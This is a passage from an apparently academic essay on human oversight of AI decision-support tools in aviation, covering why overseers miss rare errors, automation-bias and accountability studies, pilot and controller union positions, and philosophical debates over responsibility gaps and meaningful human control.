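Rare errors are hard to catch because overseers seldom encounter them. Suppose a system gives a controller 500 recommended instructions per shift, and one recommendation in 100,000 is unsafe. The controller will receive an unsafe recommendation once every 200 shifts on average, or about once a year. If the errors occur at random, more than a third of controllers will receive none in a given 200 shifts.

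Suppose also that the controller wrongly challenges only one safe recommendation in 1,000, or one every two shifts. That still adds up to about 100 false challenges for every real error, so even if the controller challenges every unsafe recommendation, only about 1% of challenges will be correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of outputs that are unsafe, *h* the share of unsafe outputs that the overseer doubts, and *f* the share of safe outputs that the overseer doubts, then

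share of challenges that are right = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In the example, *p* is 0.00001, *h* is 1 and *f* is 0.001, so about 1% of the controller's challenges are right. For half of them to be right, the controller could wrongly doubt only one safe recommendation in 100,000.

Telling the controller to be more vigilant doesn't solve this. A more suspicious controller catches more unsafe recommendations but also challenges more safe ones. Only better information or skill can reduce both kinds of error. After a year of mistaken challenges, the controller also has reason to think their doubts are nearly always wrong. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system works reliably.

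An employer with 1,000 such controllers, however, will have about 1,000 unsafe recommendations a year for them to catch. Even if they catch 95%, they will miss 50. The controllers who miss them may be just as careful as their colleagues. The employer can predict roughly how many errors will get through, but not who will miss them.

### How the time available changes the result

In the example, if the controller has time to check and each check takes two minutes, the 100 false challenges take a little over three hours across 200 shifts. That is a small amount of time to spend to stop one unsafe instruction. But the controller can't check every recommendation, because spending two minutes on each of 500 would take nearly 17 hours.

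Now suppose the controller has only ten seconds and can't check the recommendation. The controller must either follow it or replace it with a hurried decision. Since only about 1% of the controller's doubts are right, replacing the recommendation reduces the risk only if the controller's hurried decisions are unsafe less than about 1% of the time. A controller under pressure may not be that reliable, so accepting a recommendation that seems doubtful could be safer.

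Bainbridge made a similar distinction for industrial plants. People can handle a failure if the process can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought no one should build the plant. Between these cases, people can sometimes gain time with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking. A manufacturer that relies on this has to be right about how fast people react, which became a central issue in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

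Carvell and colleagues explain that trainees at NATS, the main British air navigation service provider, learn to give instructions that should keep aircraft separated even if the controller says nothing more. Software that followed the same method would give its overseer longer to notice a mistake. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié and Kebir, 2026) describes workshops with expert controllers that led to limits on what they would delegate, on the timing of handovers and on how far ahead the software should show its intentions.

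### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions an overseer must meet to reduce risk effectively. The table applies them to an air traffic controller, drawing on the example Gaube and colleagues use to illustrate their framework.

| Condition | What it requires | What the controller has | What can take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that would prevent the harm | Authority to override or switch off the tool and to instruct pilots | Too little time for an instruction to take effect |
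| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and choose a remedy | Radar, flight strips, alerts, and knowledge of aircraft and local airspace | False alerts, missing data, or an error that looks like a normal output |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | Professional training and fitness for duty | Exhaustion, or work so dull that anyone's mind would wander |
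| Fitting intentions | Wanting to reduce the risk | A professional commitment to safety | Pressure to keep traffic moving |

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible. So an airline that admits its pilots couldn't detect a fault can't consistently hold them morally responsible for missing it.

The third condition, self-control, is more lenient than many employers would be. Sterz and colleagues say overseers lack self-control if their job is so uneventful that a normal person cannot help losing concentration. This would excuse a controller whose attention drifts after hours of watching a quiet screen, but not one who decides to watch a film.

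Gaube and colleagues write that infeasible oversight is "almost unheard of" in air traffic control. Controllers monitor traffic continuously, compare the software's predictions with radar and other sources, and can reject a recommendation or ask a supervisor for help. If the main systems become unusable, many organisations have a basic backup that lets them land all the aircraft safely.

The optimism fits air traffic control as it is now, with controllers making the decisions themselves. But Gaube and colleagues use the case to illustrate how to document oversight, and they did not measure how many errors controllers catch. Their case also includes software that recommends how to resolve conflicts, a kind of decision support that Carvell and colleagues found missing from current operations. Gaube and colleagues list heavy workload and unclear division of duties between controllers and supervisors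 as ways oversight could fail. They also say the software might solve one conflict and create another, or lack information that the controller has.

A controller is more likely to lack epistemic access than any of the other three conditions. Without it, the controller may have the authority to reject a recommendation but no reason to do so.

### What helps overseers catch errors

Sterz and colleagues cite several studies in which overseers caught errors. Even among Skitka's students, results varied widely. In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and the aid again failed to announce six events. Nearly half of the crews caught all six.

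That experiment also tested remedies. Students who learned about the two kinds of error during training followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or adding a second crew member. None of these measures reduced errors of omission. An airline that responds to an accident by reminding its pilots to check the automation may therefore achieve little.

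Practice with actual failures seems more promising. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter a system's errors in training can become better at recognising them later. They also suggest having overseers form their own opinion before they see the system's output, so that the output doesn't influence them. This would suit a dispatcher with an hour to plan a flight better than a controller with a full sector. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance.

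Another method is to have the software offer several answers when it is uncertain. In research that Sterz and colleagues describe, a system produces a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one option, the system acts on it. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, and for some tasks this made the joint decisions of person and system more accurate. The overseer can spend time on the uncertain cases, but has no chance to catch the error when the system acts on a single wrong answer.

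Some errors are easier to find away from the control room. Carvell and colleagues had instructors grade Hawk and Falcon on simulated traffic, using standards adapted from those for human trainees, long before either program could affect a real flight. Gaube and colleagues recommend that supervisors, engineers and developers also review records of accepted and rejected recommendations once a system is in service. In the numerical example, each controller sees about one unsafe recommendation a year, but the employer's records contain about 1,000, so engineers could find a pattern that no individual controller could see.

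### Errors that overseers can and cannot catch

Premise 2 is false for errors that are plainly visible to a trained overseer who has minutes to respond. If a tool recommends that an aircraft climb through another aircraft's altitude, and both are on the radar display, a rested controller with a manageable workload should notice. So should a dispatcher who has an hour to review a route through a forecast storm. Automation bias makes them more likely to accept the recommendation, but they still have the knowledge and the opportunity to reject it.

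The premise that overseers cannot catch a machine's errors is true for errors that look just like good outputs, failures that leave only seconds to act, and emergencies that demand skills the overseer has had no chance to practise. It is also true in most cases where a system that seldom fails omits something without warning, unless the overseer has a separate reason to check.

Many errors are hard but not impossible for an overseer to catch, for example when a controller gets a real warning among a dozen false ones near the end of a long shift.

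Makers and regulators find many of the obvious errors before a system enters service, and automatic checks can stop others, so the errors that reach an overseer are more likely to be rare or hard to recognise. This supports the claim that overseers often can't catch the errors that matter most, particularly with mature systems that act by themselves. The argument is weaker for planning tools such as SMART and Flyways, because their users usually have time to question a recommendation and know things about the weather and local traffic that may reveal a mistake.

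## The case for leaving the overseer fully responsible

Pilots and controllers were responsible for the safety of flights long before machine learning, and many people in aviation want to keep it that way. The Aviation Week opinion piece *AI Cannot Replace Human Responsibility In Aviation* points out that FAA standards put human responsibility first even for uncrewed aircraft. People who hold this view can accept that overseers sometimes miss errors through no fault of their own, and still argue that flying is safer, or that the arrangement is fairer, if overseers know they will answer for whatever happens.

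### One person in command

In an emergency, someone has to decide quickly. Suppose smoke enters the cabin over the sea, and an AI system recommends a large airport forty minutes away, but the captain prefers a short runway fifteen minutes away. If the captain needs anyone's agreement, minutes pass in argument. When several people share a decision, each may also assume that another is dealing with it. These risks are a good reason for the rule that gives the pilot in command final authority.

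A collision over Überlingen in southern Germany shows how dangerous it can be for a crew to get instructions from two authorities. On July 1, 2002, an airliner and a cargo aircraft were converging at the same altitude. The controller told the airliner's crew to descend, and then their collision-avoidance system, a form of conventional automation, signaled them to climb. They followed the controller. The cargo crew followed their own system's signal to descend, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

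The accident supports the argument for one clear authority, but that authority doesn't have to be a person. ICAO now instructs pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even if the controller disagrees. While a crew does so, the controller is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. ICAO therefore clarified the chain of command and relieved an overseer of responsibility in the same situation.

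Command and blame also differ in timing. The captain must choose a runway within seconds, whereas investigators have months to work out who contributed to an accident. A defender of sole responsibility could reply that captains will hesitate if they expect an argument later about who was at fault. But captains who expect to take all the blame may hesitate too, for example by calling the airline for approval before they try something unusual.

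Naming a commander doesn't give that person control. Systems that take over an aircraft's flight path in an emergency can move decisions from controllers on the ground to equipment on board. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA, 2026) notes that this raises the question of who is responsible for the aircraft's path. If a controller can no longer direct the aircraft, a rule that the controller is in charge won't help anyone act faster.

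### Whether accountability makes overseers more careful

People who expect to answer for a result have a reason to check their work. Supporters of sole responsibility argue that overseers will check less if an airline or manufacturer shares the blame. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites research in which accountability reduced some biases and encouraged more complex thinking. But much of that research was about people dealing with other people, and Wilkins was unsure whether the results would apply to automated systems.

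Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in an experiment published in 2000, using simulated flights like those in their 1999 study. They held some students accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, some for something narrower, such as response speed, and some for nothing. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for the narrower goals did not have this benefit, so what an employer holds people accountable for seems to matter.

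In a study of professional pilots, however, accountability had no significant effect. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpit displays fly simulated scenarios in which they could make either kind of error. Some of the pilots were made accountable for their performance.

The pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance, and for how they used the automation, were significantly more likely to double-check it against other information. They also made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, reported the same pattern among students in a parallel experiment.

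The second comparison is weaker evidence than the first because the researchers assigned the accountability instructions but couldn't control how accountable pilots felt. Conscientiousness may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. Pilots who had flown well may also have been more willing to say afterwards that they felt accountable.

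The instructions had no clear effect on pilots, possibly because airline pilots are already accountable. They can lose their licences and, in a real aircraft, their lives. A researcher's request to justify a simulated flight adds little to that, whereas it may be the only reason a student has to concentrate. If this explanation is right, making pilots solely responsible would also add little to their motivation.

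Newer studies of other kinds of work have had mixed results:

- **Hiring.** Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had people select job applicants with the help of an AI system. Some were told that the system could make errors, some that they were responsible for the decision, and some only general information. Those who knew about the errors checked more than the general group, but those who knew they were responsible did not.
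- **Combat identification.** *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports on 52 students who identified targets in a simulation. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but among accountable students this difference disappeared.
- **Spotting fake reviews.** The researchers behind *Raising the Stakes* (2024) put people under pressure with payments and time limits. Depending on how the AI explained its advice, pressure made people either better or worse at using it.

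The combat experiment is the most favourable to the incentive argument, but even its better aid was wrong in a fifth of cases. Someone who expects frequent errors can catch many of them by trying harder, whereas an overseer in aviation may not see one for a year. An ongoing experiment, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is directly testing whether accountability for an AI tool's errors changes how much people rely on it, but it is due to run until December 2027 and concerns forecasts of product demand.

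The kind of accountability overseers face may matter more than whether they bear it alone. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* (2026) proposes that accountability works best when people expect to explain how they reached a decision to someone competent to judge it. If that person cares only about the outcome or wants to punish, the effect may be weaker, or people may become defensive. This prediction is about teachers, but it fits the pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation. An airline could ask pilots to explain their checks without holding them solely responsible for an accident.

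A rough calculation shows why a larger penalty might not produce more checking. In the earlier example, a controller receives 500 recommendations per shift, of which one in 100,000 is unsafe. If a two-minute check always reveals the problem, the controller must spend an average of 200,000 minutes checking to catch one unsafe recommendation. That is about 3,300 hours, or two years of eight-hour shifts at 200 shifts a year.

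For a controller who cares only about their own career, checking is therefore worthwhile if they would lose more than two years' work by missing an error. They could easily lose that much if their licence were permanently revoked. So the controller already has enough reason to check every recommendation, but lacks the time, and doubling the penalty wouldn't give them more of it.

The operating organisation could employ more controllers or reduce the number of recommendations each one handles. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that automation bias depends partly on the system's design, which its provider controls, and partly on organisational and other factors that the organisation using it controls. If incentives work, makers and operating organisations should have them too, and holding the overseer solely responsible would remove some of theirs.

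### Consent to the role

A first officer who becomes a captain gets more pay and authority and takes on more responsibility. Nobody has to accept the promotion. Captains also know that equipment fails, and passengers rely on them to take charge when it does. It seems unfair for a captain to enjoy the benefits of command for years and then reject its main burden after an accident.

This is a strong reason to hold captains to their duties, but it depends on what they agreed to. Many pilots and controllers trained to oversee conventional automation, before their employers brought in machine-learning systems. They can say that the job has changed since they accepted it. Their employers may reply that aviation technology has always changed and that anyone who stays accepts the new terms. But a controller who leaves may have no other local employer, and the qualification is of little use in other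 careers.

IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) describes how little say air traffic control officers (ATCOs) often have over AI tools. IFATCA complains that developers tend to involve controllers late, for example when a tool is already in simulator trials. It wants controllers to be free to decline an AI tool until liability is settled, and asks what liability they would face for declining. If refusing a tool is as risky for controllers as using it, their use of it isn't good evidence of consent.

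Suppose, though, that a controller knows all the risks and freely agrees to bear them. The agreement could make the controller liable without making them blameworthy. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay it if the friend doesn't, and can't complain that this is unfair, but the guarantor didn't default on the loan. In the same way, a controller could agree to bear a penalty for the maker's mistakes, but the mistakes would still be the maker's.

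### The machine as an excuse

Because almost every airline flight involves some automation, almost any careless pilot could claim that a machine misled them. Investigators often can't tell whether a pilot trusted a display after thinking about it or just didn't look. A defender of sole responsibility may therefore prefer a rule without exceptions, which would sometimes be harsh on careful pilots but would prevent careless ones from avoiding responsibility by blaming the software.

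Cummings, writing mainly about military systems, also warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that accountability could erode if computers weaken users' sense of moral agency and responsibility. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues gives this some support, since people whose AI left them only one action felt less responsible for a crash. An overseer who feels that the machine is in charge may stop looking for its mistakes.

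However, a rule without exceptions would punish overseers for errors that no check could have revealed, and the punishment couldn't help them catch such errors. For errors that they could have caught, a narrower rule is enough. It would excuse overseers for the machine's error only if they did the checks that the situation allowed. A dispatcher who never opened the weather chart would have no excuse under this rule, even if the route-planning software was badly designed.

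To apply the narrower rule, investigators need to know what the overseer saw and did. They can't rely on the pilot's memory, because the pilots Mosier and colleagues studied were likely to "remember" cues they expected but that had not been present. An honest pilot may therefore describe a check against an instrument reading that never appeared. Recordings of the displays and the pilot's actions would help to expose a careless pilot and would protect a careful one whose account seemed implausible.

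The worry about excuses also applies to companies. If the overseer is always solely responsible, a manufacturer that ignored reports of false alerts can blame the person who was on duty. Anyone who dislikes excuses has as much reason to object to this one as to the pilot's.

### What pilots and controllers ask for

Pilots' own organisations accept much of the traditional view. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) published a joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, in 2025. They write that "ultimate responsibility still lies with human operators", by which they mean pilots, controllers and maintenance staff. They add that a human should always be the final authority.

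They also demand that these people keep a "commensurate degree of control, understanding and authority" over the systems as long as they are accountable for the outcomes of decisions made with AI. For pilots, ECA and IFALPA say this means an AI system should offer options, never a single fixed outcome. It should show how it selected them and how confident it is. The pilot should choose among them or reject them all, start any action, and be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output.

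ECA and IFALPA also oppose sharing decisions with an AI system, because it may then be unclear whether responsibility lies with the pilot or the system. They warn that people may try to "offload liability" in ways that conflict with making the best decision. They give no example, but a captain who doubts a recommendation might still follow it because the airline would find it harder to criticise them for following the system than for overruling it.

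Under this position, it is fair to hold pilots accountable only if they have both control and understanding. ECA and IFALPA consider "black box" systems, whose decisions people can't understand or trace, unsuitable for safety-related uses in aviation. Many large neural networks would fail that test. An airline that installed one anyway would be asking its pilots to answer for outcomes without the understanding that their own associations consider necessary.

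"Ultimate" responsibility is also different from sole responsibility. ECA and IFALPA want an AI system's authority and liability to match those of any normal aircraft system. When a normal component is defective, its maker may be liable even though the captain is in command. ECA and IFALPA also call on regulators to define who is responsible as AI systems gain influence over decisions, which would be unnecessary if it were always the pilot.

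One of their demands could make pilots easier to blame. If the system presents three bad options, the pilot still has to choose, and the choice will look like the pilot's own mistake. A choice gives the pilot real control only if at least one option is safe, or if the pilot has the time and information to find another.

The pilots want enough control to match their responsibility, whereas controllers would instead reduce the responsibility to match their control. Under a policy quoted in IFATCA's 2025 paper, a controller's responsibility should be "proportionally decreased in accordance with the level of automation" and with the controller's ability to intervene. An airline or air navigation service provider could satisfy either group's principle, but it would violate both if it reduced an overseer's control and left the responsibility unchanged.

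IFATCA's *Review of Automation Policies* (2024) contains two specific exemptions. Controllers should not be liable for incidents caused by inaccurate data they couldn't check, or for a loss of separation caused by a resolution advisory (an automated instruction to manoeuvre to avoid a collision). The first exemption closely follows the principle that blame requires knowledge. The second is broader, and if applied literally it might protect a controller whose earlier carelessness made the advisory necessary.

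Both federations represent the people who would take the blame, so they have an interest in limiting it. Pilots' associations also have an interest in keeping pilots in command, which may make them more willing to accept responsibility. Their willingness shows that people can defend human command without accepting unlimited blame, though it doesn't prove that the arrangement is fair.

### Final authority and sole blame

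The argument from command gives a good reason for one person to have final authority, because two people with that authority could give contradictory orders. Blame can be shared without this problem, because a captain and an airline can both be at fault for the same accident.

The other arguments support holding overseers to account for their own part. They should do the checks they have time for, keep to the duties they accepted, and face criticism if they were careless. None of this requires the maker or the operating organisation to be free of blame, and the evidence from pilots gives no reason to think that overseers would check less if either shared it.

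Final authority gives an overseer more to explain than a passenger or a junior colleague has. A captain who accepts a bad diversion should be able to say which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. But the captain can't explain why the system's training data contained so few winter diversions, or why the airline bought the system after a short trial, so investigators would have to ask the maker and the airline.

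## Whether sparing the overseer leaves no one responsible

The maker and the airline may have excuses too. An engineer can truthfully say that nobody could have predicted the system's output, and an airline can say that it bought an approved system and followed the manual. If the overseer also has a good excuse, there may be no one left to blame. Some people see this responsibility gap as a reason to keep the overseer responsible after all.

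### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started the debate by asking how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The operating manual specifies what a machine will do, so users who follow it know what to expect and accept responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

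Matthias thought that learning machines disrupt this arrangement. His argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between suitable alternatives.
2. A learning machine's behaviour comes from its training and, in some cases, from its experience in use. Its maker therefore can't predict what it will do in a particular situation.
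3. Its user can't predict this either, and often can't supervise the machine, because it has better information or works too fast.
4. So for some of the machine's actions, no one has enough control to be responsible.
5. Society won't give up these machines, because simpler programs can't do the same work. The gap will therefore persist unless moral practice and the law change.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted that particular wait.

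Step 2 is weaker for aviation than for the lift. Matthias was especially concerned about machines that keep learning in use, and aviation's systems generally don't do this. Engineers can therefore test the exact version that controllers will use, although they know only how it performed in the tests.

Step 3 is true of only some errors. Matthias listed radar-based flight control among the systems that have better information than their users. But an overseer with a radar display and several minutes to spare can catch many of a tool's obvious errors.

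The argument's main weakness is that it requires too much prediction. Matthias knew that makers can often predict how frequently a machine will fail, but he dismissed such statistics because they don't guarantee that any particular action will be free of error. Blame doesn't normally require that kind of foresight. An airline that neglects its tyres is at fault when one bursts, even though it couldn't predict which landing would burst it. An employer that can expect its controllers to miss about 50 unsafe recommendations a year knows enough to decide whether that is acceptable. In a footnote, Matthias allowed that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without properly advertising its dangers.

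Even if the argument succeeds, it gives no reason to blame the overseer. Matthias wanted to avoid the injustice of holding people responsible for machines they couldn't sufficiently control, and an overseer may have had no more control than the maker.

### Four kinds of gap

Matthias was mainly concerned with blame, but *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) treats the gap in blame, or culpability, as only one of four. The aviation examples in the table are hypothetical.

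| Gap | What is missing | Example in aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | An inspection tool passes over a picture of a cracked turbine blade, although its maker tested it carefully and the technician had no reason to look further |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to each other | A captain can't tell the first officer why a diversion was a good idea, except that the system recommended it |
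| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | A state air traffic service can't explain why it delayed certain flights, because a private company keeps the workings of its model secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | A maker's engineers assume that controllers will catch any errors, so they never test the tool on unusual traffic |

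Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think gaps in culpability matter because people who expect to escape blame have less reason to prevent harm, and because victims may be less likely to receive compensation. Victims and the public may also look for a scapegoat, and an overseer is an easy choice.

Excusing an overseer from blame doesn't by itself create the other three gaps. A blameless captain can still explain a diversion if the system provided enough information. If it didn't, punishing the captain won't help the captain explain it. Khomkhunsorn, in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (2025), goes further and argues that AI creates gaps in accountability and active responsibility but none in culpability.

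### Whether a gap in blame is a problem

Bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone involved took reasonable precautions. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that people can accept similar failures from AI, provided the technology reduces overall risk, keeps the risk to each person low and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable. But they object that engineers might decide what is "feasible", and that standards of reasonable care are much less settled for AI than for bridges. In aviation, regulators can set the standard, but they are still working out what to require of machine-learning systems.

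Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks people who worry about responsibility gaps to explain more clearly when they occur and why they are bad. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that it makes no sense to be indifferent to a responsibility gap, since the word "gap" implies that something is missing that ought to be there. This may be right about the word, but Königs could call these cases blameless harms instead. The absence of blame is a problem only if someone deserved blame, or if blame served a purpose that nothing else could.

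Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face choices in which every option does serious wrong, and they can suffer badly for having made one. Delegating such a choice to a machine could spare them that suffering. For example, if two aircraft in distress needed the same runway at once, a controller might be grateful for a system that chose between them. But few errors in aviation involve such choices. When a tool fails to report that two aircraft are converging, there was a right answer and the tool missed it.

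In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap and describes moral responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies. Engineers can correct a faulty tool or withdraw it from service. But the tool can't apologise, and a bereaved family would probably still want a person or an organisation to explain what happened.

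### Looking further back for someone to blame

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm, because it acts on their orders, so they can be responsible for what it does even though they don't choose each target.

In aviation, Himmelreich's reasoning could still make the overseer responsible, since a captain is also a commander. A captain who switches on an optional tool in unsuitable conditions has made a decision much like a military commander's. But if the airline requires its captains to use the tool on every flight, a manager at headquarters gave the order, and the same reasoning suggests that manager is responsible.

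Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp also deny that there are responsibility gaps. In their view, either a harm is blameless or people involved earlier are to blame, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They think the real problem is a control gap, which exists when a machine's control over its own behaviour isn't good enough to keep the risk acceptable. A conflict-detection tool could therefore have a control gap for years before anyone is hurt, and punishing a controller afterwards would not close it.

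Veluwenkamp returned to the subject in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025). He argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating problems of knowledge from problems of control is useful to accident investigators. If they can't tell whether a maker or an airline deleted a warning from the manual, they need better records. If the controller was the only person watching a tool but couldn't correct it, someone has to change the controller's job or the tool instead.

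### Answering without being at fault

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces too many responsible people, not too few. On his account, people are responsible for a harm, in the sense of having to answer for it, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. This holds even if they did nothing wrong.

Kiener uses Bernard Williams's example of a driver who kills a child despite driving carefully. The parents can fairly ask him what happened, and it would be disrespectful for him to call it bad luck and walk away. He owes them an explanation, and perhaps an apology, but doesn't deserve blame.

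A controller who made every required check could be in the same position after a collision. Even if the controller isn't to blame, they should still explain to investigators what was on the display and what they did about it. The engineers who trained the tool, the managers who introduced it and the officials who approved it should also explain what they did.

One difficulty in applying this account to overseers is that they usually err by failing to stop something, and philosophers disagree about whether a failure to act can cause harm. Kiener leaves responsibility for omissions aside. The difficulty matters little in practice, because a controller's duty to keep aircraft apart is reason enough to ask why the controller didn't act.

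Some philosophers would say that answering for an error without being at fault isn't real moral responsibility, or that it still leaves no one to blame. Kiener replies that once a society has a fair and workable way of making people answer, it is unclear why it would also need someone to blame. Blame may be appropriate if the answers show that somebody was at fault.

Kiener has also argued that people can voluntarily take responsibility for AI's harms by declaring that they do. The obvious objection is that a declaration can't create responsibility out of nothing. He now suggests that the people involved were answerable all along, and that the declaration lets others hold them answerable without unfairly singling them out. His book (Kiener 2025) develops both ideas and connects them with the law. Nyholm and Lang similarly propose that those involved with opaque AI in healthcare share some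 responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault.

An airline could follow this advice by announcing, before it introduces a tool, that it will answer publicly for the tool's errors. The airline's promise would be more useful than a pilot's, because the airline can get information from the tool's maker and change its own procedures. It would also be more clearly voluntary, since controllers may have little choice about what their employer asks them to sign.

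Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a military commander could accept blame in advance for anything an autonomous weapon might do. But this promise does not make a commander blameworthy if they do nothing wrong. Similarly, an air traffic controller who agrees to bear the penalty for a manufacturer's mistakes does not become blameworthy for them.

### The problem of many hands

Long before AI, large organisations made it hard to find someone to blame. When many people contribute to a bad result, each can say their own part was minor. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Machine learning involves even more people, since a model may depend on data from several organisations and software from several more.

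Kiener gives the example of a self-driving car. Carol writes software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres on their own would have caused the crash.

The philosopher Sara Bernstein holds that people are responsible in proportion to their causal contribution, but how much Carol and Dan each contributed to the crash depends on what causation is. If causing something means supplying the energy that produces it, each made only part of the contribution. If it means making a difference to whether it happens, each contributed fully, because the crash required both of them. An engineer who says "I only did a small part" is assuming that the first theory is correct.

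Michael Zimmerman argues that two people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, although neither is solely responsible. He rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, in which each person's slice shrinks as more people share it.

But many people may each be slightly at fault without anyone being seriously at fault. Suppose a data supplier loses a few records, a tester skips one of 400 tests to meet a deadline, and a manager postpones a refresher course by a month. Each deserves mild criticism, and together they have made a collision more likely, but none of them deserves as much blame as people might think appropriate for the collision.

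Kiener describes a practical dilemma in which it isn't feasible to hold everyone answerable, but it is arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. Blaming the controller alone is unjust in this way. The dilemma is less severe in aviation than in many industries, because accident investigators already examine design, maintenance and management as well as the crew's actions. An organisation can also answer for hundreds of its staff.

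### Whether a company can be blameworthy

If companies can deserve blame, there may be no gap in responsibility in many cases where no individual did much wrong. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that an organisation is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and can act on its judgment.

Pettit and Christian List answer the objection that a company's judgments are only those of its staff by giving cases in which the two differ. Suppose three managers at an air navigation service provider must decide whether to introduce a tool. They agree to introduce it only if the maker has tested it well enough and the controllers have had enough training.

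| | Enough testing? | Enough training? | Introduce the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's procedure has the managers vote on testing and training separately, both pass by two votes to one and the tool goes into service, even though two of the three managers think it shouldn't. The decision results from the company's procedure as well as the managers' opinions, so criticizing the managers as individuals may miss part of what went wrong.

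Pettit's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but the courts found no individual whose faults seemed to match the scale of the disaster.

Sceptics about blaming companies point out that a fine may hurt employees and passengers who did nothing wrong, but that affects how to penalise a company, not whether it deserves blame. They add that a company can't feel guilt. This is more serious, because many philosophers think blame is partly an appeal to the other party's conscience. But a company can still acknowledge a fault, apologise and change its procedures, which is much of what people want from someone they blame.

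Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, by contrast, count companies among the sources of gaps in culpability. Blaming a company can protect individuals. But if Manager B knew that the training was dangerously poor and didn't mention it at the meeting, the company's fault doesn't excuse that silence. Even if the sceptics are right that a company can't be blameworthy, it can still be accountable for an accident and liable for the damage.

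### Meaningful human control

Organisations can also try to prevent gaps in responsibility before anything goes wrong. One approach is "meaningful human control", a term from debates about autonomous weapons. Many governments in those debates agreed that people should keep control, but few could say exactly what this required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions, called tracking and tracing.

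**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter to them. It has to do so across a suitable range of circumstances, not just in the ones that happen to occur. For a conflict-detection tool, this requires roughly that

- if two aircraft were going to pass too close together, the tool would give an alert; and
- if they weren't, it wouldn't.

A tool can score well in tests without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies. It was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

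**Tracing** requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that the person must be able to carry out the role.

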